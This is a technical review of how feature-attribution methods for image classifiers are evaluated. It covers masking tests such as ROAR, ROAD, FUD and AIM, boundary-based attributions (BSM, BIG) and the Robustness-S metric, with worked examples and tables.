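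Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by MoRF and by LeRF and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Replacing the constant colour with the new fill raised the correlation from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it. The new fill also made retraining nearly redundant, since rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 for MoRF and 0.94 for LeRF. ROAD therefore skips retraining and takes less than 1% of ROAR's time.

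Leakage through retraining can't fully explain why the rankings disagreed, because they disagreed just as much without retraining, when the model couldn't have learned what the masked regions meant. Much of the disagreement without retraining probably arose because the masked inputs were unlike the training data.

In ROAD, a fill good enough to hide the mask may also restore the evidence that masking was meant to remove. Directly adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging the neighbours of an isolated missing pixel nearly reproduces it. When an attribution map's high scores are scattered, the pixels it ranks highest therefore appear unimportant. Compact holes are harder to fill. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that blurring an attribution map improved its ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than it improved the ROAR score.

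### Adapting the model instead of replacing it

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) keep the constant fill and get the model used to it by fine-tuning for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) with one randomly placed patch missing from half of the images. They then delete each patch of a test image in turn, record how far the class logit falls, and correlate the patches' ranking by logit drop with their ranking by total attribution score.

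The position of a missing patch is independent of the class, so $I(M; C)$ is 0 and the mask carries no information about the class. The same fine-tuned model can also be used to evaluate every attribution method, whereas ROAR requires new models for each. Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photos slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. With the most damaging patch deleted, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, so a good part of the original drop occurred because the model was unfamiliar with missing patches.

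Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could alter the model's behaviour, and similar accuracy doesn't rule this out. The test also deletes only one patch at a time, so it misses patches that can substitute for each other, like the two inputs of an OR. But it ranks logit drops within each image, so a large margin doesn't hide the differences between patches.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2025) traces part of ROAR's trouble to negative scores. Suppose grey fur appears in 100 photos of wolves and 50 of huskies, and a model treats it as evidence for "wolf" and against "husky". ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so it removes the fur from the wolf photos and leaves it in the husky photos, where its score is negative. Huskies go from a third of the animals with visible grey fur to all of them, and a model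 retrained on the masked photos learns to recognise huskies by the feature that used to count against them. Cai and colleagues prove that masking increases a feature's information about the class in this way when two classes share the feature.

Such negative scores are more common when a method attributes the softmax probability rather than the logit. A feature that raises the "husky" logit by 1 and the "wolf" logit by 3 lowers the probability of "husky", even though it supports that class.

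Cai and colleagues therefore keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest, so higher accuracy after retraining means a better attribution. To save time, they fine-tune the explained model instead of training a new one, and in the version that needs the least compute they adjust only its last layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the epochs, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Adjusting only the last layer also keeps the result closer to the explained model, because the layers that extract features from the image don't change.

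With 90% of the features removed, the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG all did worse than random under ROAR on three small datasets. When the test kept the top features instead, IG consistently came first. Cai and colleagues count this in favour of their scheme because IG has the strongest theory behind it. But if ranking IG first is a reason to trust the scheme, that ranking can't also be evidence that IG is good. Cai and colleagues also argue that the fill should match the attribution's baseline, since the scores describe a change from that baseline. This is reasonable, but it favours IG, and the black cat example shows that an error can go unnoticed when the attribution and the test use the same baseline. The shape of the kept region could also leak the class, although a model that can adjust only its last layer is less able to use it.

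The scheme doesn't always favour IG. On SwinT, an image transformer trained on ImageNet, IG was almost indistinguishable from random scores. Cai and colleagues suggest that most of the path from baseline to input may be saturated, or that effects cancel along it. They illustrate cancellation using $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The two features are equal everywhere on the path, so both gradients are 0 and IG assigns both features a score of 0, even though changing only one of them would change the output.

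### Filling the gaps with a diffusion model

Image generators fill in masked pixels more realistically than averages of neighbouring pixels do. Zhu and colleagues' method, FUD, keeps the top-ranked pixels and generates the rest with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a plausible image in many small steps. After each step, FUD resets the kept pixels to their original values.

A good generator creates a new problem. Given a cat's ear, it may draw the rest of the cat, and the model's confidence would then reflect the drawing. FUD counters this with a "no new class evidence" term. At each step, the image $x_t$ moves in the direction

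$$\nabla \log P(x_t) - \nabla \log P(y \mid x_t)$$

plus some noise. The first gradient comes from the diffusion model and makes the image more realistic. The second comes from the classifier under test and points towards higher confidence in the class $y$, so subtracting it steers the fill away from that class. Classifier gradients mean little on an image that is mostly noise, and Zhu and colleagues therefore switch the second term on only for the last 5% of the steps.

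On ResNet-50, the detector of unfamiliar inputs scored 0.69 on FUD's images, 0.71 on ROAD's, and 0.90 on those from ordinary deletion and insertion. Lower scores indicate more realistic images, so ROAD's simple averaging achieves most of the gain in realism. A hundred diffusion steps take about four seconds per image.

The ranking of the 11 attribution methods changed a great deal under FUD. ISA, which searches repeatedly for important features, ranked first on ordinary insertion but tenth on FUD. A version of IG that uses points on the decision boundary as baselines ranked ninth on deletion and first on FUD. Ordinary IG ranked seventh on insertion and third on FUD.

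Zhu and colleagues trust FUD's ranking more, partly because confidence falls more steadily as FUD removes features. For IG on ResNet-50, a measure of how consistently confidence falls increased from 0.22 to 0.69, where 1 means it never rises. Erratic curves are a warning sign, but a steady fall doesn't prove the test is good, because removing evidence against a class should raise confidence.

The added term is also a mild adversarial attack, because it changes the image in the direction that most reduces the model's confidence. If the kept features leave the class ahead by only a small margin, the term could push the image across the decision boundary even though those features were sufficient. For a similar reason, Zhu and colleagues never test the low-ranked features alone, where they expect adversarial effects to dominate the result. FUD therefore tests whether the top-ranked features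 are sufficient, but not whether they are necessary.

### Adversarial replacement

Nieradzik and colleagues change every pixel by one brightness level out of 255, up or down, whichever the gradient indicates will worsen the prediction more. They then undo the changes in order of attribution score and measure how quickly the confidence recovers. There are no visible masks, and the images look the same as the originals throughout. In all 15 combinations of dataset and network, the method correctly ranked random maps last and an edge detector second to last.

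Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, use larger adversarial changes as replacement values in ordinary MoRF and LeRF tests. AIM ("adversarial information masking") works as follows:

1. Start from a slightly randomised copy of the input and take ten steps that increase the model's error, never letting any feature move further than a set limit from its original value.
2. Choose the limit so that replacing every feature reduces the model's accuracy to roughly chance.
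3. Copy the adversarial values into the top-ranked features for MoRF, or the bottom-ranked ones for LeRF, and leave the other features alone.
4. Record the accuracy as the share of replaced features grows to 50%, and compare the areas of the two curves.

They compared AIM with zeros and with an extended version of ROAD's interpolation on nine datasets of images, sounds and EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The table shows which attribution method ranked most faithful under each replacement. "Absolute" versions ignore the signs of the scores.

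| Features | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image regions | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Sound waveform | Absolute gradient | Absolute IG | Absolute IG |
| Sound spectrogram | Absolute SmoothGrad | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG channels | Squared SmoothGrad | IG | IG |
| EEG time windows | Squared SmoothGrad | Absolute gradient × input | IG |
| EEG frequencies | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

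In every row, the top method under AIM differs from the top method under the other two. Some of these differences are trivial, such as on images, where SmoothGrad-CAM++ had an area between the curves of 0.538 under AIM and Grad-CAM had 0.533. On spectrograms the disagreement is large. The plain gradient scored 0.657 with interpolation, the best of any method, but 0.003 with AIM, about the same as random scores.

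Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the size of the gradient matches the model's behaviour better than its signed value in this setting, but the design of AIM may be enough to explain the result. An adversarial step moves each feature in whichever direction hurts the prediction, so for small steps, replacing feature $i$ increases the error by about $\varepsilon\,|g_i|$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change and $g_i$ is the gradient of the error. The gradient's sign has no effect on this increase, but a signed ranking puts large negative gradients at the bottom, where LeRF replaces them and increases the error as much as MoRF does at the top. Absolute gradients would then score higher than signed ones on AIM for almost any model. The same calculation applies even more closely to Nieradzik and colleagues' test, which uses the smallest possible step and ranked SmoothGrad and the plain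 gradient first on all three of its datasets.

When Hesse and colleagues deleted whole patches on ImageNet, signed scores often did better than absolute ones. Deleting a patch measures what its content contributed, while an adversarial change measures how sensitive the output is to changes there. In the BlockMNIST experiment of Shah and colleagues, the gradient highlighted an uninformative half of the image because a digit could have appeared there. AIM could highlight uninformative regions too, since it doesn't require a sensitive region to contain any evidence.

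### The random-attribution check

Hsieh and colleagues test the replacement methods on random attributions, for which the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves should average 0. They take larger areas as a sign of bias from the masking, and report that AIM generally came closest to 0.

The check can't detect damage that affects both orders equally. By Hama and colleagues' symmetry argument, the expected area is 0 for every replacement, however much it distorts the input. A larger value can indicate too few random draws or a procedure that selects top and bottom features differently. Replacing features with zeros passes the check easily on images, with an area of −0.001.

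The published values are also inconsistent with each other. Besides the area between the curves, Hsieh and colleagues report the area over the MoRF curve and the area under the LeRF curve, both scaled by the accuracy lost when every feature is replaced. By their definitions, these two areas must add up to 1 plus the area between the curves. For random attributions, the table compares the reported area between the curves with the value calculated from the other two areas.

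| Features | AIM: reported | AIM: implied | Interpolation: reported | Interpolation: implied | Zeros: reported | Zeros: implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image regions | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.022 | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| Sound waveform | 0.003 | −0.003 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.003 | −0.004 |
| Sound spectrogram | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.088 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| EEG channels | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.046 | −0.004 |
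| EEG time windows | 0.003 | −0.009 | 0.006 | −0.007 | 0.126 | −0.019 |
| EEG frequencies | 0.003 | −0.046 | 0.002 | −0.081 | 0.069 | −0.020 |

Most of the apparent bias from replacing masked features with zeros on EEG disappears in the implied values, as does AIM's advantage on EEG frequencies. Averaging the absolute gap could produce this difference, because chance variation would then look like bias.

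When masked pixels were set to zero, the area over the MoRF curve was 0.763 for random attributions and 0.762 for Grad-CAM, so blacking out the regions Grad-CAM ranks as most important did no more harm than blacking out random pixels. With AIM, the areas were 0.527 for random attributions and 0.724 for Grad-CAM. Scattered black pixels evidently severely disrupt a network's predictions if it has never seen them. Song and colleagues found that once the network is retrained, scattered pixels do far less harm than a block. A compact map can therefore score better or worse than a scattered one, depending only on how the test handles the masked pixels.

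### What consistent rankings can and can't prove

Hsieh and colleagues also ranked the attribution methods by MoRF and by LeRF under each replacement and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They report that the rankings agreed most under AIM in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and feature type, under interpolation in 10 and under zeros in 8, although their detailed results give 31 for AIM and 9 for interpolation. On ImageNet, however, the rankings agreed most under interpolation for all three networks, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 under AIM. Correlations under zeros were −0.31 to −0.62, so methods that did well in one order tended to do badly in the other.

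Agreement doesn't prove that a test is unbiased, because a bias that affects both orders in the same way also produces agreement. For example, a test that ranked maps only by how blurry they are would be perfectly consistent. Hsieh and colleagues make this point about interpolation, which can score well on consistency when the filled image still contains evidence for the class. Similarly, if AIM favours absolute scores over signed ones in both orders, that alone makes the two rankings more similar. Signed and absolute versions were compared only on sound and EEG, where AIM had 25 of its 30 wins.

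The MoRF and LeRF rankings need not agree, because MoRF tests how well a method finds necessary features and LeRF tests how well it finds sufficient ones, and a method can be better at the first than the second. Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement might not be desirable. A strongly negative correlation still suggests a problem, since it's hard to see why the methods best at finding necessary features should be the worst at finding sufficient ones.

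Rankings also change from one model or dataset to the next. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested eight attribution methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their Spearman correlation was above 0.8.

| What changed between the two rankings | Strongly correlated |
|---|---|
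| Model | 2 of 18 pairs |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 pairs |
| MoRF or LeRF | 0 of 9 pairs |

They repeated the comparison with ROAD on four combinations of dataset, model and masking order, and again found no strong correlations. ROAD had made MoRF and LeRF agree more closely in Rong and colleagues' experiments, but those covered only two datasets and closely related networks.

The rankings hardly changed between checkpoints of the same network from epoch 50 to epoch 200, so they weren't simply noise. Some of the variation between models may be genuine. For example, IG could be more faithful on a network whose outputs saturate less, and a good test should detect that. The results don't separate such differences from artefacts of the masking, which also vary from model to model.

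Duan and colleagues combined all their rankings into one, in which gradient × input came first and IG second. In Hsieh and colleagues' image tests, gradient × input had the smallest area between the curves of any real attribution method, both with AIM and with interpolation. Both groups used ImageNet and ResNet-50 among other datasets and models. When choosing an attribution method for a particular network, it is better to test the candidates on that network, with at least two kinds of replacement, than to rely on either ranking.

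## Testing attributions against the nearest decision boundary

AIM uses adversarial changes to fill in masked features, but such changes can also locate the nearest decision boundary. Researchers can then check whether an attribution identifies the features whose changes reach that boundary most directly. This check needs no replacement value because it moves features in whichever direction changes the class, and only as far as necessary.

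Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, argue that an explanation of a classifier should depend only on its decision boundary. Developers usually train classifiers for accuracy, so the probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and people are affected by the decision rather than the probability. An applicant refused a mortgage may not care that a better credit score would have lowered their estimated default risk from 0.62 to 0.61, but probably wants to know what would have changed the bank's answer. This argument is good for yes-or-no decisions but weaker when people act on the probability itself.

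### The direction perpendicular to the boundary

Wang and colleagues begin with a linear two-class model. The shortest way across its flat boundary is along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. They consider the normal the only vector that faithfully explains the classification.

For example, the decision boundary of $F(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ has the normal vector (3, 4), whose length is 5. At the input (2, 1), the output is 5, so the distance to the boundary is 5/5 = 1. Reaching the boundary requires a change of 1.67 if only $x_1$ changes, or 1.25 if only $x_2$ changes.

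The plain gradient and SmoothGrad are both (3, 4) for this model, so they rank $x_2$ first, as the normal does. IG with a zero baseline gives scores of 6 and 4, so it ranks $x_1$ first. As in the investment example, neither ranking is wrong, because the normal shows which feature flips the prediction most easily and IG shows which contributed most. Calling the normal the "only faithful explanation" is therefore too strong.

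### From one flat boundary to many

In a ReLU network, each unit is either on or off for a given input. Inputs with the same pattern of active units form a region in which the network is linear, so the gradient is constant there. If the nearest piece of the boundary lies in the input's own region, the gradient is normal to it. Otherwise, the gradient is normal to the boundary that the region's linear function would produce if extended beyond the region, and the real boundary may have a different position and orientation. Wang and colleagues point out that attacks taking many gradient steps usually outperform single-step attacks, which suggests that the two boundaries often differ.

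A function of two features is enough to show the problem:

$$f(x) = \min\big(3 - x_1,\ 4(1 - x_2)\big)$$

Suppose a model computes $f(x) = \min(3 - x_1,\ 4 - 4x_2)$ and predicts the positive class when $f > 0$. At the input (0, 0), the first term is smaller, so $f = 3$ and the gradient is (−1, 0). Following the negative gradient leads to the boundary at $x_1 = 3$, which is 3 units away. The nearest boundary is only 1 unit away, at $x_2 = 1$, where the normal is (0, −4). The gradient at the input is perpendicular to this normal, so it assigns zero attribution to $x_2$, the feature that can flip the prediction with the smallest change. The output of 3 also differs from the distance of 1, which shows why confidence is only a rough proxy for distance to the boundary.

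### A bound on the gradient's error

Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient is close to the nearest normal if it changes slowly around the input. Write $g(x)$ for the gradient at $x$. Their smoothness assumption is that, for some constants $\lambda$ and $\delta$, every point $x'$ within a distance $\delta$ of $x$ satisfies

$$\|g(x') - g(x)\| \le \lambda\, \|x' - x\|$$

If the closest boundary point $x'$ is within this distance and $n$ is the normal there, then

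$$\|n - g(x)\| \le \lambda\, \|x - x'\|$$

Because $n$ is defined as the gradient at $x'$, the bound follows directly from applying the assumption to the boundary point. The bound loosens as the boundary gets further away, although the actual error need not grow. For example, in a linear model $\lambda$ is 0, and the gradient is right at any distance.

In the min example, the gradient jumps from (−1, 0) to (0, −4) where the second term becomes the smaller one. The jump has length 4.12 and its nearest point is 0.243 from the input, so $\lambda$ must be at least 4.12 / 0.243 = 17. At a distance of 1, the bound therefore allows an error of 17. The actual error is 4.12, which is worse than the error of 4 from an attribution of all zeros. The bound holds here but is too loose to be useful. It is informative only for models whose gradients vary slowly, as Wang and colleagues expect of adversarially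 trained networks.

They also prove a result for SmoothGrad, which equals the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. For a network with one ReLU layer, the upper bound on the difference between the smoothed gradients at the input and at the boundary falls as the noise increases. But in such a network the gradient for a class always points along the same weight vector, so the theorem bounds only their difference in length. Evidence about direction in deep networks has to come from experiments.

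### Boundary-based saliency and boundary-based IG

Wang and colleagues propose two attributions that use the boundary directly. Let $x'$ be the closest adversarial example, meaning the closest input that the model assigns to a different class, and let $f_c$ be the logit of the original class $c$. The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the gradient at $x'$, and boundary-based IG (BIG) is IG with $x'$ as the baseline:

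$$\text{BSM}(x) = \nabla f_c(x'), \qquad \text{BIG}(x) = \text{IG}(x;\, x')$$

In the min example, $x'$ is (0, 1), or strictly a point just beyond it, and BSM is (0, −4). For BIG, $x_1$ scores 0 because it doesn't change along the path. The gradient for $x_2$ is −4 over the first three quarters of the path and 0 over the last quarter, an average of −3. Multiplying this average by the change in $x_2$, −1, gives a score of 3. This matches the rise in output from 0 to 3, as completeness requires.

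BSM describes only one piece of the boundary, though many may lie near an image. BIG's path runs through several regions of the network and weights each region's gradient by the length of path inside it. Wang and colleagues see this as a way to include more nearby boundaries without the distant ones that a path from a black image would cross.

The definition of BSM has a flaw when there are more than two classes. It uses the gradient of a single logit, but the normal to the boundary between "cat" and "dog" is the gradient of the margin between their logits. If the cat logit is $x_1 + x_2$ and the dog logit is $x_2$, only $x_1$ affects which class wins, so the normal is (1, 0), but BSM gives (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas's objection to single logits applies here too, and using the margin in the definition would fix the flaw.

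### Does a boundary point settle the choice of baseline?

BIG is attractive because it seems to free users from picking a baseline. Picking one remains a practical problem, and *FRInGe* (2026) still describes different baselines as giving qualitatively different explanations. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) presents adversarial examples as baselines that remove this ambiguity. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue that a neutral baseline must by definition lie on the decision boundary, because the model has no preference between the classes there.

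Choosing a baseline on the boundary isn't enough to determine the scores, though. In the min example, the corner (3, 1) is also on the boundary. On the straight path from there to (0, 0), the first term is always smaller, so IG gives $x_1$ a score of 3 and $x_2$ a score of 0, while BIG gives them 0 and 3. The two attributions credit opposite features, even though both baselines are neutral and both sets of scores add up to 3. Morasso and colleagues accept that a further criterion has to select one boundary point for each input. They tested their search only on synthetic data.

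Taking the nearest point is one such criterion, but which point is nearest depends on the units. If $x_1$ is measured in units ten times larger, its boundary moves from 3 to 0.3 and becomes the closest, so BIG switches all its credit from $x_2$ to $x_1$ even though the model hasn't changed. Pixels share a scale, but a lender's table mixes dollars with numbers of missed payments. Vlassopoulos and colleagues require users to standardise and decorrelate such features before measuring distance.

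### Finding the nearest boundary in practice

Finding the exact closest adversarial example for a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Wang and colleagues run three attacks and keep the closest example that any of them finds. The first is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps away from the predicted class while staying within a set distance of the input. If PGD fails, they try again with a larger limit. The other two are the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, and a self-tuning version of PGD.

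| Model | Search succeeded | Average distance, PGD only | Average distance, all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 98.7% | 0.412 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 99.9% | 1.288 | 1.096 |
| ImageNet, standard | 72.1% | 0.549 | 0.548 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 74.1% | 2.870 | 2.617 |

On the standard CIFAR-10 model, PGD alone overestimated the distance to the boundary by a factor of more than three, partly because its perturbation limit increased in steps of 0.2. Adding more attacks can only shrink these distances, so even those in the last column are upper bounds on the true values. Morasso and colleagues also say that adversarial searches in general locate the boundary imprecisely.

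On ImageNet, the search found no adversarial example for 28% of the images on the standard model. When the search fails, the procedure returns the last point that PGD reached, which the model still assigns to the original class, so the boundary attributions for these images aren't computed at a boundary. The failures are probably concentrated among the inputs furthest from the boundary, since the search on this model stopped at a distance of about 1.1. The bound on the gradient's error is also loosest for the furthest inputs.

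### The gap on standard and robust models

Wang and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between ordinary attributions and the boundary versions to test whether adversarial training reduces it. All the models are ResNet-50s, and those in the last three rows differ in the size of the input perturbations used in training.

| Model | Gradient to BSM | IG to BIG |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 59.96 | 31.22 |
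| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 1.23 | 2.73 |
| ImageNet, standard | 8.48 | 17.07 |
| ImageNet, total change up to 3 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet, each pixel up to 4/255 | 2.25 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, each pixel up to 8/255 | 1.61 | 1.45 |

With adversarial training, the gap between IG and BIG on ImageNet falls from 17.07 to 0.69, a factor of 25. Wang and colleagues interpret this as better alignment with the boundary, but the distance depends on both the direction and the size of the attributions. If adversarial training made every attribution 25 times smaller without changing its direction, the gap would shrink just as much. Training a model not to react to small changes probably does make its gradients smaller. Measuring the angle between the two attributions would distinguish these explanations. In the min example, the gradient and the normal are 90 degrees apart, and rescaling the model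 would not change that.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations* (2023) proposes that attributions look sensible to people when they line up with the directions in which natural images vary. This is a competing explanation for why robust models have clearer heatmaps, and it doesn't involve the boundary. Both explanations could hold for robust models, so a smaller gap between their attributions and the boundary version is not evidence for one over the other.

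### Do boundary attributions find the object?

Wang and colleagues also checked how well each attribution matched hand-drawn boxes around the objects in 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photos. "Overlap" is the area shared by the box and the positively scored pixels, divided by their combined area. "Inside" is the share of the total positive score that falls in the box. "Positive" is the sum of the positive scores in the box, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all scores in the box.

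| Method | Standard: overlap | Standard: inside | Standard: positive | Robust: overlap | Robust: inside | Robust: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| BSM | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| IG | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

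BSM, the attribution closest to the original idea, does no better than the plain gradient on any of these measures, even on the standard model, where the two vectors differ greatly. Wang and colleagues conclude that one piece of the boundary isn't enough and that BIG does better by including more pieces.

Part of BIG's lead could come from how its scores are calculated. An attack lowers the class score by moving each pixel against its gradient $g_i$. After one small step of size $\varepsilon$, the difference $x_i - x'_i$ is $\varepsilon g_i$, and multiplying by the gradient gives a BIG score of about $\varepsilon g_i^2$. Such scores are positive both inside and outside the box, which would account for the high values in the "positive" columns. Having more positive pixels also raises the overlap, even if they are placed at random. If a box covers half the image and a random half of all pixels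 have positive scores, the overlap is one third, the same as the gradient's. With a random 61% of pixels positive, it rises to 0.38, the same as BIG's.

Squaring the gradient also makes a heatmap sharper. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that an earlier method, IDGI, reduced noise compared with IG by weighting contributions by the squared gradient. The squared plain gradient would therefore be a useful control, since it needs no search for a boundary. On the robust model, BIG places 74% of the positive score inside the box, against 65% for IG. This result is harder to attribute to signs alone, but squaring could still contribute to it.

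Boxes can only test plausibility, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some are too large or leave out relevant objects. One of their examples does test the model, using a photo labelled "Labrador retriever" that shows a black dog and a white dog. IG with a black baseline gives the white dog substantial credit, whereas BIG mostly highlights the black one. Removing the black dog changed the prediction to "English foxhound", while removing the white dog left it unchanged. This supports BIG, but only for one image.

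Masking tests on a larger sample are less favourable. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AttEXplore*, ran deletion and insertion on 1,000 ImageNet photos.

| Network | Insertion: BIG | Insertion: gradient | Insertion: IG | Deletion: BIG | Deletion: gradient | Deletion: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.356 | 0.397 | 0.227 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.227 | 0.256 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
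| VGG-16 | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.017 |

BIG scores clearly better than IG on insertion and slightly worse on deletion. Compared with the plain gradient, it scores worse on insertion and slightly better on deletion. If the nearest boundary held the best explanation, BIG would probably have a clearer advantage over the plain gradient, which ignores that boundary. However, these tests measure the effect of removing features, which is not what BIG measures.

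### Robustness-S: how far features must move to flip the prediction

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, turn the distance to the boundary into a test that works for any attribution. Let $S$ be a set of features and $y$ the predicted class. Robustness-S is the size of the smallest change to the features in $S$ that flips the prediction while all the others stay fixed:

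$$\varepsilon^*_S = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the class of } x + \delta \text{ is not } y \text{ and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S$$

The test calls an attribution's top $K$ features relevant and the rest irrelevant, and measures two distances:

- If only the relevant features may move, a small change should be enough, so lower is better. This is a form of necessity.
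- If only the irrelevant features may move, flipping the prediction should take a large change, so higher is better. This is a form of sufficiency.

Repeating the measurements for different values of $K$ gives two curves, and the area under each curve is a score. The min example has only two possible rankings, and $K = 1$ distinguishes them.

| Top-ranked feature | Only the relevant feature moves (lower is better) | Only the irrelevant feature moves (higher is better) |
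|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, as in the gradient | 3 | 1 |
| $x_2$, as in BSM and BIG | 1 | 3 |

The gradient's ranking is worse on both measures. An ordinary deletion test that masks features with the corner values (3, 1) couldn't distinguish the rankings, because masking either feature alone takes the output from 3 to 0.

Robustness-S can make dark fur lighter, so it avoids the problem with the black cat. It can also detect when the absence of a stroke is evidence. A handwritten 7 has blank pixels at its upper left, and a stroke there would turn it into a 9. Those blank pixels help the model recognise a 7, but IG with a black baseline always scores them zero.

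Like the Minimal Subset score, Robustness-S is the same for logits and probabilities. In a linear two-class model, the distance to the boundary when only the features in $S$ may change is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector restricted to $S$. A larger margin multiplies every distance by the same factor and doesn't change the order of the features, so a correct ranking looks correct at any distance from the boundary. But inputs far from the boundary have more weight in an average over a dataset. Dividing each distance by the distance when all features may change would cancel the margin in the linear case.

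### What Robustness-S rewards

The plain gradient did surprisingly well on 100 examples from each dataset. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did much worse. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues' own method, Greedy-AS, builds the relevant set step by step to optimise these scores.

| Method | MNIST: relevant move (lower is better) | MNIST: irrelevant move (higher is better) | ImageNet: relevant move (lower is better) | ImageNet: irrelevant move (higher is better) |
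|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |
| Gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| IG | 91.97 | 85.98 | 46.28 | 26.01 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
| Random | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 |

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues suggest that the gradient benefits from not assuming a reference value. A more direct explanation is that the test and the gradient both measure sensitivity. In the linear model $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, the feature with the larger weight always flips the prediction with a smaller change, whatever its value. IG's scores of 6 and 4 are exactly right as contributions, yet its ranking does worse on Robustness-S. IG's ranking does better on a deletion test with zeros, because setting $x_1$ to 0 flips the prediction and setting $x_2$ to 0 doesn't. A poor Robustness-S score is therefore not evidence that an attribution misstates contributions.

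Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues argue that their scores also roughly bound the insertion and deletion scores, because an adversarial change is the worst possible change. The bound holds only for masks that stay within the distance tested. In the min example, with $x_2$ fixed, no change to $x_1$ smaller than 3 flips the prediction, but a mask that sets $x_1$ to 5 does.

### Attributions read off the closest adversarial example

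The most obvious way to do well on this test is to find the closest adversarial example and give high scores to the features it changes. In *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) prove that this works. If the closest adversarial example changes $k$ features, any set containing those $k$ features can flip the prediction with the smallest possible change. An attribution that ranks them first therefore gets the best possible value from step $k$ onwards.

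Their own method, EVA, has this property. It computes the largest lead that any other class can gain over the original one within a given distance, then repeats the calculation with one feature held fixed. The feature's score is how much the lead falls. In the min example with a distance of 1, the largest lead is 0, a tie. With $x_2$ fixed, only $x_1$ can move and the largest lead falls to −2, so $x_2$ scores 2. Fixing $x_1$ instead leaves the largest lead at 0, so $x_1$ scores 0. In practice, EVA replaces the exact leads with guaranteed upper bounds, so the theorem holds only approximately.

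Robustness-S is partly circular as a test of BSM and BIG. Both methods start from the closest adversarial example, so a good score would mostly confirm that the search for that example succeeded. It wouldn't be independent evidence that the nearest boundary is the right thing to explain.

But the guarantee applies only from step $k$ onward. With the usual Euclidean distance, the closest adversarial example typically changes nearly every pixel a little, so $k$ is close to the total number of features. Once every feature may move, all rankings score the same. In Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues' results, a counterfactual method that searches for a nearby input of another class scored 69.88 on MNIST when the irrelevant features moved, not far above the 64.44 of a random ranking. The circularity matters most when the closest adversarial example changes few features, as in the min example, or when a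 method optimises the score directly.

Greedy-AS directly optimises the test score, using the same PGD attack that computes it. PGD finds only an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary, so a method can look good by ranking as relevant the features that PGD happens to exploit well, or as irrelevant those on which it happens to fail. Fel and colleagues compared nine methods on MNIST and found that Greedy-AS had the best Robustness-S but the worst deletion and insertion scores. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues had found it best on both deletion and insertion, also on MNIST. Both groups used random replacement values, but one tested a convolutional network and the other a network with only dense layers. The results don't show whether this difference explains the contradiction.

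A fairer evaluation would use a different attack from the one that produced the attribution. It could also add a verification method, which proves that no flip exists within some distance. The attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest flip and the verifier gives a lower bound, so a ranking that does best on both is more trustworthy. Verification is still too slow, or its bounds too loose, for large networks. For ImageNet, Fel and colleagues had to replace part of the guarantee with random sampling.

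### Are points near the boundary like the training data?

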